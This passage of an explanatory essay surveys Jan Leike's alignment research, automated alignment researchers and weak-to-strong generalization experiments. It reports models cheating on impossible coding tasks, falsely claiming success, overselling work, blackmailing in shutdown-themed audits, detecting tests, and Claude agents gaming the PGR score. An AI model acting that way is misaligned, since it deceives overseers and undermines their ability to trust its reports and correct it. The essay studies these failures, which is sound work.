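Leike answered that nobody knows the order in which models acquire skills, but that developers can measure it. They can test how well a model lies or could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it is for research. He also thought the automated researcher needed no long-term goals. People could give it small jobs, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and combine the results. This might make it less capable than a system trained on whole projects, but it would not have to compete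 with other companies' products.

Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole problem. Leike said that people could put the broader goal in the instructions and reward the model for suggestions that looked better than their own. This avoids the need to train a model on the outcome of a four-year project, but it makes the reward depend on what looks good to a person, the weakness that scalable oversight is supposed to fix.

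Leike conceded that an automated researcher could also speed up work on making AI more capable. He argued that if both fields got equal help, alignment would gain more because fewer people worked on it. This is true if each field gets the same amount of extra labor, but if each gets labor in proportion to its current budget, alignment stays as far behind as before. The argument therefore depends on companies giving alignment research a generous share of their computing power, which Leike and OpenAI later disagreed about.

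### Honest researchers and wrong conclusions

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even AI researchers that are trying to help could persuade a company that a dangerous successor is safe. All four authors, including Irving, work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they thank Leike for reviewing the paper.

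In 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have answers that experts can check and agree on. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Alignment research has many of these, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. So researchers have to run substitute tests and judge how much the results reveal.

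Training AI systems on human approval makes their errors on these tasks harder to find, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these, but in alignment research a company might already have released the dangerous model by then.

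Even studies that are individually sound can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Copies of one AI system share their training and are likely to share assumptions too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, recursive reward modeling may not help, because some of the smaller questions still require judgment and the method has no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

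Leike's closest answers are in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay he published in January 2026, before their paper. He expects alignment researchers to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because it will be working in their own field. Some parts of the work, including weak-to-strong generalization, also have usable scores. Where good judgment is hard to automate, he suggests training models on examples of it, or letting them try many ideas, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times.

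Scores and readable work are his better answers, although someone still has to decide whether a good score means that a model is safe. Replication is weaker because it catches accidents, but a model that repeats an experiment a hundred times on a false assumption will get the same wrong result. Selecting the most striking of many findings can even favor those that best mislead reviewers. A reader's comment below the essay adds that seemingly crisp work also requires judgment, such as deciding what to plot, so people can't simply isolate the fuzzy parts and check them.

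### Is the automated researcher "in sight"?

Leike wrote in the same essay that he had never been more optimistic. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough about deceptive, test-cheating models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well." His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, while another judges the result. By this measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was considerably better aligned than the models from that May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good. Blackmail and similar behavior in such tests fell to almost zero after Anthropic trained against it.

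Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Anthropic also used them to decide what to fix, which gives its models an advantage. Some models can detect when they are being tested, but Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model also behaved better.

He considers the automated researcher "in sight" because Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and had passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas. In the essay's informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That implies one person with the tools did the work of about 1.1 to 1.3 people without them, far less than the tenfold gain at the bottom of the range Leike gave Filan. Models have improved a great deal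 since then.

Anthropic's scalable oversight research concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

Leike's colleague Hubinger had argued in November 2025 that alignment remained a hard, unsolved problem. Like Leike, he thought most current models were fairly well aligned. He expected the difficulty to come later, when people could no longer oversee the models' work and when training on long, ambitious tasks might reward seeking power. Leike agrees that the hard problem is unsolved, but he is more hopeful because he expects models to improve in small steps, each of which people can check, until a trustworthy automated researcher can take over.

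Evidence from 2026 makes that checking look harder. In April, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems often oversell their work, hide its problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. He was describing his own experience, not an experiment, but companies' tests found similar behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. The rates are probably lower on ordinary work, which can be completed without cheating. Still, an audit that looks for blackmail can miss an AI researcher that exaggerates its results, and the plan depends on those results.

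Leike continued to treat fuzzy tasks as an obstacle. After Anthropic tried out automated researchers in 2026, he wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating." His team had therefore assigned the automated researchers to scalable oversight, hoping that progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

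## Weak-to-strong generalization and the researchers from Leike's teams

In 2023, researchers could not test how well people would supervise an AI system much smarter than themselves, because no such system existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small language model as a substitute for the people and a large one as a substitute for the smarter system.

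### The experiment

The team first fine-tuned the small model on questions with correct answers. This weak supervisor then labeled new questions, making some mistakes, and the large model (the student) learned from those labels alone. Finally, another copy of the large model learned from the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

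PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 available points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and have a PGR of 0. Because PGR is a ratio, it can make small gains look large. If the ceiling were 62%, a student at 61% would have a PGR of 0.5 despite scoring only one point above its supervisor.

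Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student model can outperform the labels it learns from if it is large enough to have already learned a great deal from its original training text. In their view, the labels then only have to show it which task to do. Imagine a weak model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and mistakes sarcastic negative reviews for positive ones. Its labels fit the rule "positive, or negative but sarcastic" slightly better than the rule "positive". But the large model is already good at telling whether a review is positive, so after a limited number of examples it may settle on the simpler rule and get the sarcastic reviews right.

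### Results by task

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the original training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest. The student did better than its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The team got its best results on 22 language datasets, which it had turned into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of reviews. When a model at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student got larger.

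The third task, the closest to Leike's earlier work, was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded from this that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further methods.

Students failed partly because they learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the errors in the labels. Larger students copied these errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so.

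To discourage copying, the team added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, shows that the simplest version amounts to changing the labels:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

If the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance, the student leans toward "yes", and α is 0.5, the new target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%, so the student no longer has to give up its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against correct answers during development, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process,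 which makes the result more credible.

The term helps only if the student's own predictions are better than the labels. It slightly hurt smaller students, and no method worked on every task. For chess, results improved when the weak model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one. For reward modeling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR but still left most of the gap.

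### Why people may be different

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why the experiment may make the real problem look easier than it is. The first is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. If people then train it on their own judgments, it may learn to answer as a person would, even when it could give a better answer. The models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small language models.

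The other reason is that GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well. A student model trained on thousands of good answers to science questions needs little help to produce another. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a future model's best abilities may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer vision model that had been trained on unlabeled pictures. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

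EleutherAI also points out that people who supervise a model on questions they can't answer can't tell whether it has generalized as they hoped. In an experiment, researchers can calculate PGR because they have the correct answers. Without those answers, checking would require a source of truth better than people's unaided judgment, which scalable oversight is meant to supply.

### Replication and theory

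The basic effect held up when EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. It found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. None of EleutherAI's additions clearly helped. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence for a small benefit. Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of about that size.

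Theorists then tried to explain when a student should beat its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

All three quantities here are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the trained student's answers differ from the supervisor's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student picks the rule it can learn that is closest to the supervisor's labels. If it can learn the true rule, any part of the labels it fails to copy must be error, so leaving that part out brings the student closer to the truth.

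The proof assumes that if the student can learn two rules, it can also learn any blend of them. This holds if training changes only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error and notes that the guaranteed gain is zero if the student can reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, because the two then don't disagree. A student may also fail to copy its supervisor because it has seen too few labels, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes. That fits the 2023 finding that too much training on weak labels can hurt the student's performance.

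Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether the student depends on what it learned beforehand. They used hundreds of copies of two families of language models, saved at different points in their original training. Students saved early in training did not beat their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly sudden. This supports Burns and colleagues' explanation. It also makes their second worry more serious, because a student that relies on its earlier training may do much worse on subjects that training did not cover.

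Some students can outperform their supervisors without any earlier training, at least in simplified mathematical models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a case where the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. These networks are far simpler than language models, and under other conditions the student gains less or nothing.

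### A student that fails where its supervisor can't see

A model can score well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach strong ones to prefer harmless answers. A second training signal rewarded harmful choices directly in one version of the experiment and, in a more realistic version, rewarded helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

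The conflict made the students get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues defined the deception score as the share of these new errors that fell on cases where the strong model knew the answer and the weak one did not. They counted a model as knowing an answer if its confidence was above 75%. Such errors appeared in almost all of their experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models widened. Training a medium-sized model first and using it to train the largest reduced the score only somewhat.

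"Deception" is a strong word for this result, because the score measures where the student's errors fall, not whether the student was trying to hide them. Some of the increase would occur even if errors fell at random, because a wider gap between the models leaves more cases that only the stronger one knows. Whatever causes the errors, a supervisor still can't correct them in cases it doesn't understand.

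Supervision also gets less reliable when the weak model has to label unfamiliar material. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students then rarely recover as much of the gap as they do on familiar material, and they sometimes do worse than the weak model that supervised them (a negative PGR). This is discouraging for alignment because people would be supervising superhuman models on the work they know least about.

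### How the framing spread

The experiment spread partly because university groups can afford to run it, since it needs no human labelers and works with any pair of models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) adopts PGR as its measure. In November 2026, researchers were still working on how to choose a weak supervisor, the subject of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026).

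Others have used the method for purposes that have little to do with superhuman AI. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses it to train models that check reasoning in biology, where good labels are scarce. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use it to save money. They compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning, then train a larger model to favor the kinds of steps that the small one learned to favor. In about four hours on eight processors, this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 48.3% to 58.3%. They use the small model to avoid an expensive training run, while the 2023 experiment used one to represent a human supervisor. The popularity of the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" therefore overstates how many people are working on Leike's problem.

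The word "superalignment", from Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement, also stayed in use after the team of that name ended. Yang and colleagues at Renmin University and Tencent in China use it for any case in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The word also appears in the title of *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (February 2026) credits OpenAI with introducing the concept and names two general approaches, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Leike had worked on both, so the survey divides the field much as his team did.

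### Giving the problem to automated researchers

At Anthropic, Leike returned to the experiment to test whether AI could do alignment research, the central idea of the superalignment plan. PGR suits this purpose because a computer can calculate it without anyone judging the quality of the research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported asking nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise PGR, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Leike is the last of the paper's five authors.

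The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without one, they soon converged on similar ideas.

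The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit their answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. They tried to game the score in several ways, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Tests on new tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks but could not change the method itself.

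The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems, and the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If they are right, the best method remains untested at that scale, and the failure is weaker evidence against it than the summary suggests.

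In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten failures that AI companies already face, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Leike is not an author. The best methods reduced all ten and worked on larger models. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But those researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The study also measured success with existing tests, so it provides little evidence about the fuzzy tasks that Leike considers the main obstacle.

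### The people behind the work

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is the clearest case of a researcher who continued this work after leaving Leike's team at OpenAI. He was a main author of the 2023 paper, then joined Anthropic and wrote the April 2026 study with Leike and others. He is also the last of three authors on the August follow-up, so the project has continued under him without Leike as a co-author.

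The 2023 paper lists ten of its twelve authors as primary: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar and Jeff Wu. The other two are Leike and Sutskever, which fits their position as heads of the wider team. Of the ten, only Kirchner was an author on either of Anthropic's 2026 studies.

Several of these people were established researchers before they worked with Leike and should not be counted as his students. Burns came from doctoral work at Berkeley, where he had developed a way to search a language model's internal activity for signs of what it treats as true, without using labels. One of the Claude agents built on that technique in 2026 and reached a PGR of 0.93. Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, was already training models on human feedback at OpenAI while Leike was at DeepMind. Wu, a colleague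 whose research followed much the same path as Leike's, worked on InstructGPT, the book summaries and the critics before the 2023 experiment.

Leike trains people more directly through MATS, where his profile lists him as a mentor. The April study came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports people doing AI safety research. Wen and colleagues do not say which of them were fellows or who supervised whom, but Leike is listed as last author, which suggests he had a supervising role. Chen Yueh-Han, the first author of the August study, was a fellow. His co-authors, Wen and Kirchner, had both worked with Leike on the April study.
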